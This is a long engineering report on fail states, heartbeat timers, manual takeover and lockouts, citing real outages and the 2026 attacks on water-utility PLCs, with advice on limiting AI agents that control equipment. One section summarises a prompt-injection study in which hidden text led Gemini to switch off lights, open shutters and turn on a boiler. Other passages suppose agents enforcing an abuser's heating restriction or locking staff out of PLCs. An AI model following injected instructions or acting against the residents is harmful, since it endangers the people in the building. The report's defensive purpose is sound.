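| Radiator valve near exposed pipes | Local thermostat | Opens | In mild weather, when the room overheats |
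| Chilled-water valve for the server room | Local thermostat | Opens | When someone has shut it because of a leak |
| Outdoor-air damper | Local program | Closes | When the room is full of paint fumes |
| Pool chlorine feeder | Local controller, with its flow interlock | Stops | When people keep swimming in untreated water |
| Street door | Stored list of badges | Stays locked from outside, opens from inside | When firefighters need to get in and have no key |

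Every row has an exception, and some choices depend on the season. A heating valve that fails open protects the pipes in winter but wastes gas in summer. A cooling valve that fails open keeps servers running in summer but would chill office staff in winter. The designer also has to consider the equipment each valve depends on, since opening a radiator valve achieves little if the power cut has also stopped the boiler and the pump.

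People disagree most about what doors should do when the power fails. A "fail-safe" lock releases when it loses power, and a "fail-secure" lock stays locked. A pharmacy with fail-safe locks would be open to thieves in any power cut, but a door that stayed shut without power could trap people in a fire. The usual answer is a fail-secure lock that keeps the street side locked, with a mechanical handle on the inside that always opens the door. Firefighters can get in with a key from a secure box. This doesn't work for a door that people must pass through in both directions during an evacuation, so the drugs there need their own locked cabinet.

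### Sayano-Shushenskaya

On 17 August 2009, a turbine at Russia's largest hydroelectric station broke loose, and water from a reservoir about 200 metres above burst into the building. Seventy-five people died. The official inquiry blamed worn-out bolts. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2010) reports that 41 of the 49 bolts investigators evaluated had fatigue cracks, and that the turbine had been vibrating at more than five times its limit.

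Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022) explains that the intake gates, which admit water to the turbines, needed power and a command from the control room to close. The flood cut off the main and backup power and swamped the battery room, so the gates stayed open. An operator and two cleaners climbed 240 metres of stairs in the dark and closed the broken turbine's gate by hand at 9:20, then the others by 10:00. FERC's *Operational Failure Modes* (2020) gives a less specific figure of half an hour for the manual closure.

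The spillway gates, which release surplus water, had also lost power and stayed closed. The intakes were shut, so the reservoir began to rise. A diesel generator arrived at 11:00 to power a crane, and the spillway was open by 11:40.

Both the intake and spillway gates held their last position, but this was much more dangerous at the intake, which people had almost no time to close, than at the spillway, which they had days to open. Before the accident the turbine was using 256 m³ of water a second, according to Water Power Magazine. At that rate, about a million cubic metres would have entered in the 67 minutes before someone closed its gate, compared with at most 31,000 m³ if the gate had closed automatically in two minutes. (The flow through the wrecked turbine may have been quite different.) The reservoir was taking in 2,350 m³ a second, or 14 million m³ between 10:00 and 11:40, but it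 is so large that this would have raised it by only about 4 cm. It's unclear how many lives an automatic gate would have saved, because the first surge was so violent.

The owner, RusHydro, has since made the intake gates close automatically when two or three sensors trip, and set a closing time of two minutes. It put diesel generators on top of the dam, out of reach of a flood, and added an overflow spillway with no gates that could fail to open.

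A fail state should specify how fast equipment moves as well as the position it ends in. In a talk summarised by Engineering New Zealand, the engineer Don Erpenbeck says a gate this size would normally take about ten minutes to close, because stopping so much water creates huge forces. An article in Water Power Magazine suggests that the accident began when the turbine's own gates closed too fast, in under about six seconds, so that the water below them pulled apart and slammed back. The article calls this idea speculative, and the inquiry did not adopt it, but any owner of a large pump or a long pipe should ask how fast the valves can safely close.

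### When the backup depends on the same network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about seven hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* quotes the company's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, on the cause. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of the company's main network disconnected all of its data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

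A fail state then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, stop advertising themselves if they can't reach the data centres. That is sensible when one server loses its connection, because traffic goes to the others. This time all the servers lost their connections at once, so they all stopped advertising themselves, even though they still worked.

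Suppose each of a building's 40 ventilation units closes its outdoor-air damper when it loses the network. One closed damper hardly matters, but a failed network switch could close all 40 and leave the building without fresh air. A designer should therefore consider the effect of each fail state both when one device enters it and when every device does at the same time.

The outage also made the repair harder. Facebook (2021) said that the underlying fault affected many of the internal tools its engineers needed to diagnose the problem. Employees could not get into their offices, according to Data Center Dynamics, and the engineers sent to the data centres needed extra time to get through security and access the routers. Janardhan still thought the strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right for a data centre, but when a pipe bursts in a plant room, somebody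 on site needs to be able to reach a mechanical key.

Physical access can also fail for the same reason as the equipment. FERC describes the Noppikoski dam in Sweden, which staff ran from a control room 50 km away. In September 1985, heavy rain raised the water and flooded the main road, so the operator had to take a 90 km detour. A beam blocking the spillway then jammed while attached to the only hoist. Floodwater stopped a crane within a few hundred metres of the dam, which overflowed and washed away. A plan that relies on sending someone should assume they will have to travel in the weather that makes the visit necessary.

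### Cold homes and hot beds

Home equipment fails on a smaller scale, but usually with no operator on duty. In January 2016, Nest thermostats across the United States drained their batteries and stopped working during a cold spell. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a reprinted New York Times column, describes a family who woke at 4 a.m. to find their baby's room at 64 °F (18 °C), although they had set the thermostat to 70 °F (21 °C). Matt Rogers, Nest's co-founder, blamed a bug in a December software update. The bug took about two weeks to appear, so a one-week trial would not have revealed it.

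*Google's Nest thermostat bug leaves users cold, angry* (MacDailyNews, 2016) reproduces Nest's statement that the thermostats might "respond slowly or become unresponsive". Restarting one by hand took nine steps, including removing it from the wall, charging it for 15 minutes, and later charging it again for at least an hour. Nest soon reported a fix for 99.5% of customers. But an owner who was away could not carry out the steps, and a frozen pipe can burst overnight.

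The local controller itself had failed, so a second, mechanical thermostat would have helped, but a working internet connection would not. An installer can wire one in parallel and set it to turn on the heating whenever the house drops to 8 °C, whatever the main thermostat is doing. One customer who had trouble with a Nest bought a mechanical model for about $25.

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider, disrupted many online services, including the one that Eight Sleep's heated and cooled beds rely on. SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds* collected complaints from owners of unresponsive beds, including one who said their girlfriend's side was stuck at 110 °F (43 °C). When a heater under a sleeping person loses its connection, it should switch off, or at least return to a mild temperature after a few minutes, rather than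 hold its last setting.

The chief executive apologised, and within about a day the company began shipping an "outage mode" that connects the app to the bed by Bluetooth. It lets users switch the bed on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). The quick release suggests that the technical obstacle was small. One user said the company had already mentioned working on an offline mode after an outage that June, according to aggregoctt's *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. The article points to a commercial reason for delay, since a bed that works well offline makes the subscription harder to sell.

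Similar outages have continued in 2026. On 30 October, the servers of Netatmo, which makes thermostats and cameras, had problems. In a notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Server issues* (2026), the company warned that remote functions might not work but said its products would keep working on their own. That is a much better design, if it performs as the company says. Pingoru's *Brivo Smart Home gateways experiencing issues* (2026) records a fault on 27 October at Brivo, a supplier of cloud-based access control, and lists five earlier disruptions since 1 June. With disruptions about once a month, using the fallback is part of normal operation. The Brivo fault stopped live updates in the app, so an agent relying on them might have mistaken a door's old status for its current one.

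Outages can also be permanent. Bonnett (2026) points out in *The Big Problem With Smart Home Devices That Depend On Cloud Servers* that a company that goes bankrupt or changes its plans can leave a working device useless. Fingas (2026) notes in *How to keep your smart home running* that some products avoid the problem by using a hub in the home. A buyer can check whether a product works without the internet by unplugging the router for an evening before the warranty ends.

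### A timer on the agent's authority

When an agent crashes, its last command stays behind. In the office example, a damper request of 30% would remain in slot 10 of the priority array indefinitely, and the ordinary program at level 15 could not replace it. A heartbeat timer prevents this by making the agent's authority run out unless the agent keeps renewing it:

1. After each completed decision, the agent's software sends the local controller a renewal, with a counter and the time of the newest measurement the agent used.
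2. The controller checks that the counter has gone up and that the measurement is recent. If so, it restarts its timer.
3. If the timer runs out, the controller clears the agent's commands, replaces the agent's last setpoints with its own stored ones and alerts a named person.
4. The controller records any later renewals but does not act on them until a person lets the agent back in.

Tying renewals to completed decisions matters because programmers often put the heartbeat in a small separate program, which can keep sending it long after the agent has frozen.

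AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a similar arrangement in the company's cloud, where a management system must check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it. When a database failed on the night of 19 October 2025, the checks failed too and the leases began to expire. Customers' programs kept running on those servers, but AWS could not start new ones there. Continuing existing work while blocking changes would suit a lot of building equipment too.

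A heartbeat detects when an agent or controller stops responding, but not when it keeps responding with wrong output. During the same outage, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. The site could bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site shut out legitimate customers for almost three hours. FERC (2020) describes a dam where the control system was supposed to prevent water from spilling while the low-level outlets were open. A fault in the system allowed the gates to operate anyway and also bypassed the limit switch intended as a "fail safe" backup. A heartbeat can therefore supplement the fixed limits on the equipment but can't replace them.

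### How long the timer should run

The timeout depends on how fast the equipment can drift from its normal range to a dangerous state, and on how long the fallback takes to work:

longest timeout = (distance to the limit − measurement error) ÷ fastest drift − time the fallback needs

Take the 8 m tank from the Simplex example, with the same pump, gauge and three-minute inlet valve. If the agent may fill it to 7.50 m, the level could reach the brim in (50 − 2) ÷ 4 = 12 minutes, so the timeout can't exceed nine minutes. The other figures below are also illustrative:

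| Equipment | Distance to limit, less error | Fastest drift | Fallback needs | Longest timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the heating stuck on | 4.5 °C | 3 °C an hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Tank with the pump running | 48 cm | 4 cm a minute | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Server room with the cooling off | 7 °C | 1 °C a minute | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Reactor that has lost its cooling | 20 °C | 10 °C a minute | 3 minutes | None |

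The formula gives minus one minute for the reactor, so even an immediate fallback would come too late. Such equipment needs a local controller that always keeps control of the cooling, and a separate cut-off.

The drift rate has to be the worst case, because an office may lose half a degree an hour on a mild night and three degrees in a gale with a window open. A technician can measure this rate by switching the equipment off on a bad day and timing the change.

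A shorter timeout is safer for the equipment but causes more false alarms. Suppose the tank's agent makes a decision every two minutes, or 720 a day, and one renewal in a hundred arrives too late. If one missed renewal ended the agent's authority, the agent would lose it about seven times a day, and staff would soon disable the timer. With a six-minute timeout, the agent loses authority only after three renewals in a row fail, which would happen about once in four years if failures were independent (720 × 0.01³ = 0.00072 times a day). Real failures cluster, because a broken router delays every message, so the agent will lose authority more often than that, but in those cases the fallback should take over.

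### What hosted models add

Many agents use a language model that runs on another company's computers, so the response time varies with other customers' demand. An answer that usually takes eight seconds may take two minutes, and by then the conditions in the tank may have changed. The controller should discard a command if the measurements behind it are too old, even if the command has only just arrived.

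An agent tends to reach its usage limit during a fault, when it calls the model more often and is needed most. Suppose the tank's agent is allowed 1,000 calls a day and normally uses 720. By noon it has used 360. A pump fault then makes it call the model every 30 seconds, so the remaining 640 calls run out at 5:20 p.m., with the fault still going on. The owner can cap the rate of calls or keep a reserve that only an alarm releases. A provider may also tighten its limits while recovering from a fault of its own. AWS did this in October 2025, and customers trying to start machines received "request limit exceeded" errors for hours after the original fault was gone.

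A change of model is harder to notice because the heartbeat continues. Providers retire old versions, and some model names refer to whichever version is newest, so an agent that behaved well one day may be running a different model the next. Where the provider offers fixed versions, the owner should choose one and ask for a contract term requiring notice of its retirement. The renewal message can include the version's name, and the controller can refuse any unapproved version. This won't catch a change made under the same name, so the limits on the equipment must not depend on the model's behaviour.

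Anything other than a valid command, including a refusal, an apology or an unfinished answer, should count as a missed renewal. Running a smaller model on site avoids usage limits and unannounced changes, but its computer can still fail, so it needs the same timer.

### Starting again

Restoring power to everything at once can cause a second failure. An electric motor may draw six times its normal current as it starts. Ten fans that normally draw 10 amps each would need 600 amps if they started together, but at most 150 if they started one at a time. Facebook faced a similar risk on a far larger scale during its outage, when power use at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts. Janardhan feared that a sudden return would endanger everything "from electrical systems to caches". The company restored its services gradually, as it had practised in drills.

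When AWS's database recovered at 2:25 a.m., the management system tried to renew the leases on so many servers that leases timed out before it could finish. Each failure added more work to the queue, and the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers began limiting new requests and restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. Agents returning after a building's network failure could create a similar backlog, so each should wait a random time before reconnecting.

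For the office, a sensible order is:

1. Restore fire alarms, interlocks and other protection, and check that the sensors give current readings.
2. Start fans and pumps one at a time, after checking that nobody is working on them.
3. Start the boiler and chillers once air and water are moving.
4. Let the ordinary controllers bring the building back to its stored setpoints.
5. Connect the agent with read-only access.
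6. Have a person restore its write access, one system at a time.

Equipment must not carry out old commands after a failure. Suppose the agent sends "damper 100%" on a mild afternoon just as the network drops. A gateway that keeps retrying may deliver the command at 2 a.m., when it is −8 °C outside. Every command needs an expiry time, and the gateway should empty its queue before reconnecting.

The controller has to check the expiry at the moment it acts. The AWS outage began because a program checked too early. Several copies of the program were installing lists of network addresses, and each confirmed at the start that its list was newer than the one in use. One copy then ran unusually slowly, and its list replaced a much newer one that another copy had installed in the meantime. A clean-up program deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address.

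As with a Simplex switch, a person should decide when the agent gets control back. Later in the AWS outage, health checks on some healthy equipment kept alternating between "failing" and "healthy". The system repeatedly removed the equipment from service and restored it, which overloaded the health checks. Engineers turned off the automatic switching at 9:36 a.m. and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. AWS also disabled the address-installing automation worldwide and planned to keep it off until it had fixed the fault.

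The person giving consent needs to know why the agent lost control, what the equipment has done since, and whether the model or its software has changed. Waiting for consent can be inconvenient. If the timer runs out at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the office may run on its ordinary schedule all weekend and use a little more gas.

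## Keeping people from being locked out of the controls

In a lockout, equipment has power, a network connection and a working controller but does not respond to the people entitled to operate it, because somebody else controls it. The term here does not mean the maintenance practice of padlocking a machine. Attackers cause some lockouts, but so do utilities, manufacturers and other members of a household, often using access that the owner gave them. If an AI agent operates the equipment, a stranger can also cause a lockout by writing a message that the agent reads.

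The right protection depends on who has taken control. A strong password helps against an attacker, for example, but it doesn't help someone whose partner chose the password.

### The attacks on American water systems

On the morning of 27 July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, noticed that the city's water tower needed filling but the well wasn't working. "There was power — but there was no controls," the mayor, Nate George, told MPR News. Attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant. The city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to use less water because the tower was now their only supply.

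Braham was one of many targets. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, report attacks on more than 30 Minnesota water systems that Sunday and Monday. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. A later count from CISA, which appears in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), covers more than 100 exposed systems during July and at least 12 states. Many experts suspected Iran, but the US government had not officially named a culprit by 12 August, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*

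The attackers reached PLCs that were connected directly to the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses. A new password keeps the operator from logging in. After the address changes, the supervisory computer keeps sending messages to the old one and gets no reply. Rockwell Automation (2026), which made the PLCs, says the attackers turned on passwords where owners had never set any. Leaving the password feature unused therefore left the PLCs unprotected and also gave the attackers a way to lock the owners out.

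The consequences varied widely:

| Place | What went wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Well and treatment plant stopped | Residents saved water for a few hours |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Lost communication with two water towers and several sewage lift stations | Crews worked by hand, with no effect on water levels or quality |
| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Some automated controls affected | Staff kept water and wastewater services running |
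| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Some automated controls affected | The city briefly declared an emergency, but service continued |
| Clayton County, Georgia | A pump station failed in the middle of the night | Officials told residents to boil their water |

The Minnesota entries come mainly from the cities' own statements in MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026), and the Georgia entry comes from McLaughlin. Utilities elsewhere told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure matters even if the taps still run, because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

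In its 30 July bulletin, CISA (2026) described boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. According to SecureWorld, the agency said in August that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. The two statements are compatible only if CISA does not count those effects as significant.

### What manual control contributed

The FBI and EPA found that the damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. It also depended on the PLC's model, the function it supported, and whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it.

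The agencies give no figures, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to manual operation. Plymouth's crews coped well, but the city had lost communication with equipment, which may be a milder problem than a stopped well. A fair comparison would need utilities that lost the same function, some with working hand controls and some without. Still, a utility that had lost a pump's controls probably couldn't have restored the flow quickly without either hand operation or a fast way to reload the PLC.

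Accounts differ on how Braham recovered. McLaughlin reports that workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), citing CBS News, says they disconnected the affected system, reloaded it from a backup and had the plant running again after an hour and a half. Both may be true, since a crew could run the pump by hand while someone reloaded the controls.

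The water tower gave them time to do it. It usually holds enough for two days, so a 90-minute outage would use about 3% of a full tower. The tower wasn't full that morning, but even a quarter of its capacity would have lasted about 12 hours. If an agent ran the pumps, stored water would give people the same time to respond, whether an attack or a bad command caused the outage.

Restoring water service in Braham was much quicker than returning the plant to normal operation. A week after the attack, the plant was still off the internet and staff were running it by hand, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Nobody could change the treatment without being inside the plant, and the public works department had two people. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes 168 hours a week,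 which is more than four people working 40 hours each. Braham presumably didn't need constant attendance, but a plant that did could not sustain manual operation with a staff of two.

Manual control also helps only if the equipment still works. An official in New Ulm, another Minnesota city, told the New Ulm Journal (2026) that switching to manual might not help if an attacker had already burned out a pump motor. An overload cut-out wired into the motor's circuit can protect the motor until someone switches to manual, as long as nobody can disable the cut-out over the network.

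### Regaining a PLC, and checking what is in it

To recover from a lockout under Rockwell Automation's instructions, an owner needs a copy of the PLC's program made beforehand and stored elsewhere. Someone has to go to the PLC and erase its memory, which for one of the models involved means disconnecting the battery. Erasing the memory removes the unknown password, but also the program that runs the pumps. The person then restores the network address and reloads the program from the copy. Without a copy, an engineer has to write the program again.

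Reloading the copy also takes the manufacturer's programming software and a suitable cable, and one older model needs a serial connection that many laptops no longer have. A small utility whose contractor keeps the file, the software and the cable can't recover until the contractor arrives. When 30 systems in one state fail on the same two days, the contractor may have several other customers to visit first.

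A changed program may be less obvious than a lockout. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA and other agencies that was updated five days before the attack on Braham, describes an earlier victim whose PLC received an altered program. The program kept its ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without operators receiving a warning.

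A separate pressure switch wired to the pump would keep working after such a change. After any lockout, someone should compare the running program with a known good copy, even if the pumps seem fine. The backup should be checked too, because it may contain the attacker's changes if it was made after the intrusion. In the July attacks, at least one organisation found altered programs only after noticing differences between several of its sites.

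### Lockouts in an office, a power grid and a heating network

In 2021, attackers locked the firm that ran a German office building's automation out of the building's devices. The building used KNX, a common standard for connecting lights, shutters and similar equipment. The attackers erased the settings of about three-quarters of the devices and set a key that prevented anyone else from reprogramming them. People had to use the circuit breakers to turn the lights on and off.

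Limes Security, an Austrian firm specialising in industrial systems, eventually recovered the key from the memory of one of the locked devices, which let engineers reprogram the rest. It is unclear how long the whole recovery took. As with the American PLCs, the attackers used a protective feature against its owner. Having to work an office's lights from the breaker panel is only inconvenient, but the same lockout could be deadly if the exit doors depended on those devices.

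On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Some operators watched the cursor move on their own screens and couldn't stop it. The companies regained control by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within about six hours.

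The attackers had also damaged the equipment that linked the substations to the control rooms, so parts of the grid stayed under manual control for months. As at Braham, workers restored service by hand long before the controls worked again. An owner should therefore plan for hours to restore service and weeks or months to restore the controls, and check that there are enough people to run the equipment by hand until the controls are back.

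In January 2024, an attack on a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, a US company that investigates attacks on industrial systems, found that the heating controllers had been giving false measurements. Crews can open a valve by hand, but they also need to know how hot the water is and how fast it is flowing. A mechanical thermometer or pressure gauge on the pipe is useful alongside a hand valve because it costs little and can't receive commands.

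None of these attacks needed an AI agent. But connecting an agent often means adding remote access to equipment that had none, and an intruder can use that access too.

### When a utility withholds the override

On 30 August 2022, about 22,000 households in Colorado couldn't change their own thermostats for several hours. They had joined a programme that gave them a $100 credit and $25 a year for letting the electricity company Xcel Energy adjust their air conditioning on hot days. They could normally override the adjustment, but this time they couldn't, and some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C).

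Xcel told the television station Denver7 that it faced an energy emergency. A power plant in Pueblo had failed unexpectedly during hot weather, when many people were using their air conditioners. The company also said that the programme was voluntary, and that this was the first time in six years that customers had been unable to override it.

The reason is serious, because if a shortage gets bad enough, the alternative is to cut off whole neighbourhoods, leaving everyone there without air conditioning, a refrigerator or a lift. Overrides are also likely to be most common on the hottest days, when the utility most needs the reduction. Suppose each thermostat saves 1 kW, so that 22,000 save 22 MW. If 40% of customers override, the saving falls to about 13 MW.

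But a utility can plan for overrides by enrolling more households. If 10% of customers override, it would need about 24,400 households instead of 22,000 to save the same 22 MW. If 40% do, it would need about 36,700, which would be expensive but possible. It could also charge for an override, for example by withholding that year's $25, so that people who badly need cooling can still have it and others have a reason to wait.

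Consent is a weaker argument than it looks because one person in each household accepted the offer, perhaps years earlier, but everyone at home had to live with the temperature. A healthy adult can put up with 31 °C for an afternoon, but it is a risk for a frail older person or someone whose medication makes heat dangerous. The utility has no way to know who is in the room.

Xcel's reason justifies making people uncomfortable for a few hours, but not removing every local override. A better thermostat would accept the utility's setpoint only up to a fixed limit, perhaps 28 °C, and resume cooling if the room got hotter than that, whatever the utility sent. It would also have an override button for medical need. The limit and the button should both work inside the thermostat, so that neither depends on the company that imposed the restriction.

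An agent in such a home needs to know who set the temperature and why. Otherwise it may treat the locked thermostat as a fault and switch on a portable air conditioner, defeating the purpose of the programme.

### When a manufacturer breaks or withdraws control

A manufacturer can lock people out by mistake. In August 2017, LockState sent some of its internet-connected door locks an update meant for a different model. Around 500 locks stopped accepting keypad codes. They also lost their connection to the company, so it couldn't repair them remotely. Owners had to send part of the lock back, which took about a week, or wait two to three weeks for a replacement.

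Many of the locks were on Airbnb rentals, where the keypad meant hosts didn't have to meet their guests. The locks still opened with an ordinary key, but that was little help to a guest if the host had the only key in another city. A key in a mechanical lockbox near the door would have solved the problem for a small fraction of the lock's price. The manufacturer could have limited the damage by sending the update to ten locks first and waiting a few days.

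Other manufacturers have changed the terms of access after the sale. In May 2020, Wink, which made hubs for controlling home devices, gave customers about a week to start paying $4.99 a month or lose access to their devices through its service. After complaints, it postponed the charge until July. Customers had bought the hubs understanding that they would not need a subscription.

A company that hosts an AI agent has a similar power, because it can suspend an account over an unpaid bill, a suspected breach of its terms or a mistake in its own records. When the agent operates equipment, the contract should require notice before suspension, and the local controller should be able to run all the equipment without the account. The owner also needs to hold the passwords and program files. If the agent's supplier has the only copies, ending the contract could leave the owner in the same position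 as a utility with a locked PLC.

### Other people in the home

Connected devices usually give the most control to whoever installed them. Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied 18 people who lived in shared smart homes, using interviews and short questionnaires during daily life. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. This is mostly a nuisance, as when a guest can't work the lights, but in an abusive relationship it lets one person control another's surroundings from anywhere.

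The New York Times article *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (Bowles, 2018) drew on more than 30 interviews with abuse victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it, and the code for another woman's front door changed every day. Some abusers had moved out but still had access through an app.

Interviews like these are good evidence that the abuse happens and of how it affects people. We can't use them to estimate how common it is, because neither study sampled households at random and some victims may never learn that a device was responsible. A thermostat that someone else keeps changing looks much like a faulty one, and the victim may doubt their own memory, or other people may doubt it.

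Ordinary security advice can be useless against an abuser who owns the account, knows the answers to the recovery questions and paid for the equipment. The manufacturer sees that person as the authorised user and the victim as an intruder.

Physical controls help because they give the person who is present some authority. A light switch that works without the app, a thermostat dial with a guaranteed minimum and an exit door that always opens from inside all limit what a remote account can do. Every resident should also be able to see which accounts have access and which one sent the last command, without asking the account's owner.

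A reset button inside the home can remove a former partner's access, but it may also erase records that the victim will want as evidence. The sudden loss of access can alert the abuser and make the situation more dangerous. An abuser who still lives in the home can also press the button. Victims often need advice from a domestic abuse organisation before they change anything.

An agent could make this abuse easier. Instead of watching an app, an abuser could tell the agent once to keep the heating below 16 °C whatever anyone else asks. The agent might then enforce the instruction all day and give the victim a polite reason for each refusal. A home agent should therefore have a short list of actions that no account holder can forbid, such as leaving the house, turning on a light and heating a room to a safe temperature. The switches and controllers should guarantee these actions, rather than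 the agent, because the agent takes its instructions from the account holder.

### Instructions from a stranger

Someone can also take control of equipment through an agent without access to the equipment or the owner's account. Language models receive both instructions and information as text, and can treat one as the other. An agent that controls a boiler may therefore follow a command hidden in a message from outside.

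In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in content that Google's Gemini assistant read. In a Tel Aviv apartment, these instructions led Gemini to switch off the lights, open the shutters and turn on the boiler without the resident asking. Google has since added defences.

The study shows that such attacks were possible against a product in ordinary use. It doesn't measure how often they succeed against current models, which may resist them better. An owner still can't assume that a model will resist every attack, since a stranger can try many messages and needs only one to work.

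In this kind of attack, the agent sends the command from its own account, with permissions its owner gave it, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen password and the controller can't distinguish the command from a legitimate one. The defences therefore have to limit what the agent can do. An agent that reads email or web pages can go without write access to equipment and instead pass a fixed request form to a second program that accepts only a few values, so that it can ask to set the office to 20 °C but not to open every door.

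The overrides described earlier also help. If a hijacked agent writes to a damper at priority level 10, an operator at level 8 can still move it. In the apartment, a resident could turn off an unwanted light with a wall switch that the agent can't disable. The agent can lock people out only if it can also change passwords, user accounts, network addresses or priority levels, so its account should never have those permissions.

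An agent could cause the same trouble by accident. Suppose someone asks an agent to improve the security of 20 PLCs, and it sets a strong new password on each one but crashes before saving the list. The owner now has the same job as the water utilities and must visit all 20 PLCs. An agent may report that a PLC has no password, but a person should set and record one.

### Designs that give control back

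Five measures would have prevented or shortened many of these lockouts. Evidence for them varies:

| Measure | Where it helped, or who recommends it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand operation at the equipment | Plymouth, Braham and Ukraine | Needs people on site and undamaged equipment |
| Offline copy of each controller's program | Braham, by one account | May be out of date or already altered |
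| Physical key in the "Run" position | FBI and EPA | Someone has to visit the site for every update |
| Passwords that staff can reach locally | Rockwell Automation | Staff may share them too widely |
| No direct connection to the internet | FBI, EPA and CISA | Hidden connections |

Hand operation has the best record because it doesn't depend on knowing what the attacker did. It also helps against a mistaken update, a suspended account or a hijacked agent. People need regular practice to stay able to use it, and the equipment needs manual controls, such as a handwheel on a valve or a keyhole in a lock.

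The FBI and EPA advise checking a PLC's program before turning its key to "Run", because the key protects whatever program is loaded, even a bad one. Rockwell Automation notes that its Micro820 PLC has no key, so staff must set its mode with a separate display or a memory card. The key is a sensible precaution, but it has less direct evidence behind it than hand operation, because the agencies don't say how many sites it saved in July.

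Rockwell Automation recommends storing passwords in a managed vault, a program that keeps them secure. If the vault is in the cloud, it may be unavailable during the same outage as everything else. A printed copy in a sealed envelope, kept in a locked cabinet on site, works without a network. Anyone who opens the envelope should change the passwords afterwards.

Disconnecting equipment from the internet prevents the most attacks, but losing remote access is hard on small organisations. Braham's two employees, for example, can no longer adjust the plant from home. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept such technology out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. That may be the right choice for a small plant whose settings rarely change, but it also rules out a remotely hosted agent.

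A site that wants remote access can put a secure gateway between the internet and the PLCs. The gateway checks who is connecting and passes on only the traffic the site allows. An agent should connect through the gateway like everyone else, with its own account. Staff on site should be able to disconnect the agent by unplugging one labelled cable, and the pumps must keep running when they do.

The owner also has to find undocumented connections. CISA warns that operators, suppliers and contractors sometimes install cellular modems that appear in neither the site's records nor its routine security scans. An agent's supplier might add one to make support easier. Someone should open the cabinets and look for modems and antennas before the agent goes live, and again after the supplier's technicians visit.

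## Preparing people to take over by hand

A handwheel still works during a lockout, and a well-ranked control system puts an operator's command above the agent's. Neither helps unless a person can use it in time:

time to harm > detection + diagnosis + decision + travel + action

A site can time each of these steps, and the slowest one varies. In the Merrimack Valley, the controller phoned a technician two minutes after the first high-pressure alarm, but another 24 minutes passed before the technician isolated the regulators. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, which added to the decision time. An agent may shorten detection because it can watch every reading at once, but it will probably lengthen diagnosis because the person who takes over has not been following the process.

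### Thirteen chillers to restart

On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment about 18 miles (29 km) from a data centre in Microsoft's Australia East region, in Sydney. The voltage dipped and the cooling system's chillers tripped. According to Microsoft's review, quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels*, some chillers restarted automatically but 13 did not. Technicians had to go up to the roof and restart them one by one, moving from building to building.

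By the time they reached the last five, the water in the cooling loop was too warm. The chillers had an interlock that prevented a restart with water that hot, because it could damage them. The first five rows below come from Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) and the last two from DatacenterDynamics:

| Time (UTC) | Minutes after the dip | Event |
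|---|---|---|
| 08:41 | 0 | The voltage dips |
| 08:43 | 2 | Five chillers serving two data halls fail to restart |
| 10:30 | 109 | Monitors report storage and database failures |
| 11:15 | 154 | Several attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 11:34 | 173 | Staff decide to shut down the equipment in both halls |
| 12:12 | 211 | The chillers are running again |
| 13:30 | 289 | Temperatures in the halls are back within limits |

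The heat damaged some storage hardware, and a few services took until 3 September to recover fully.

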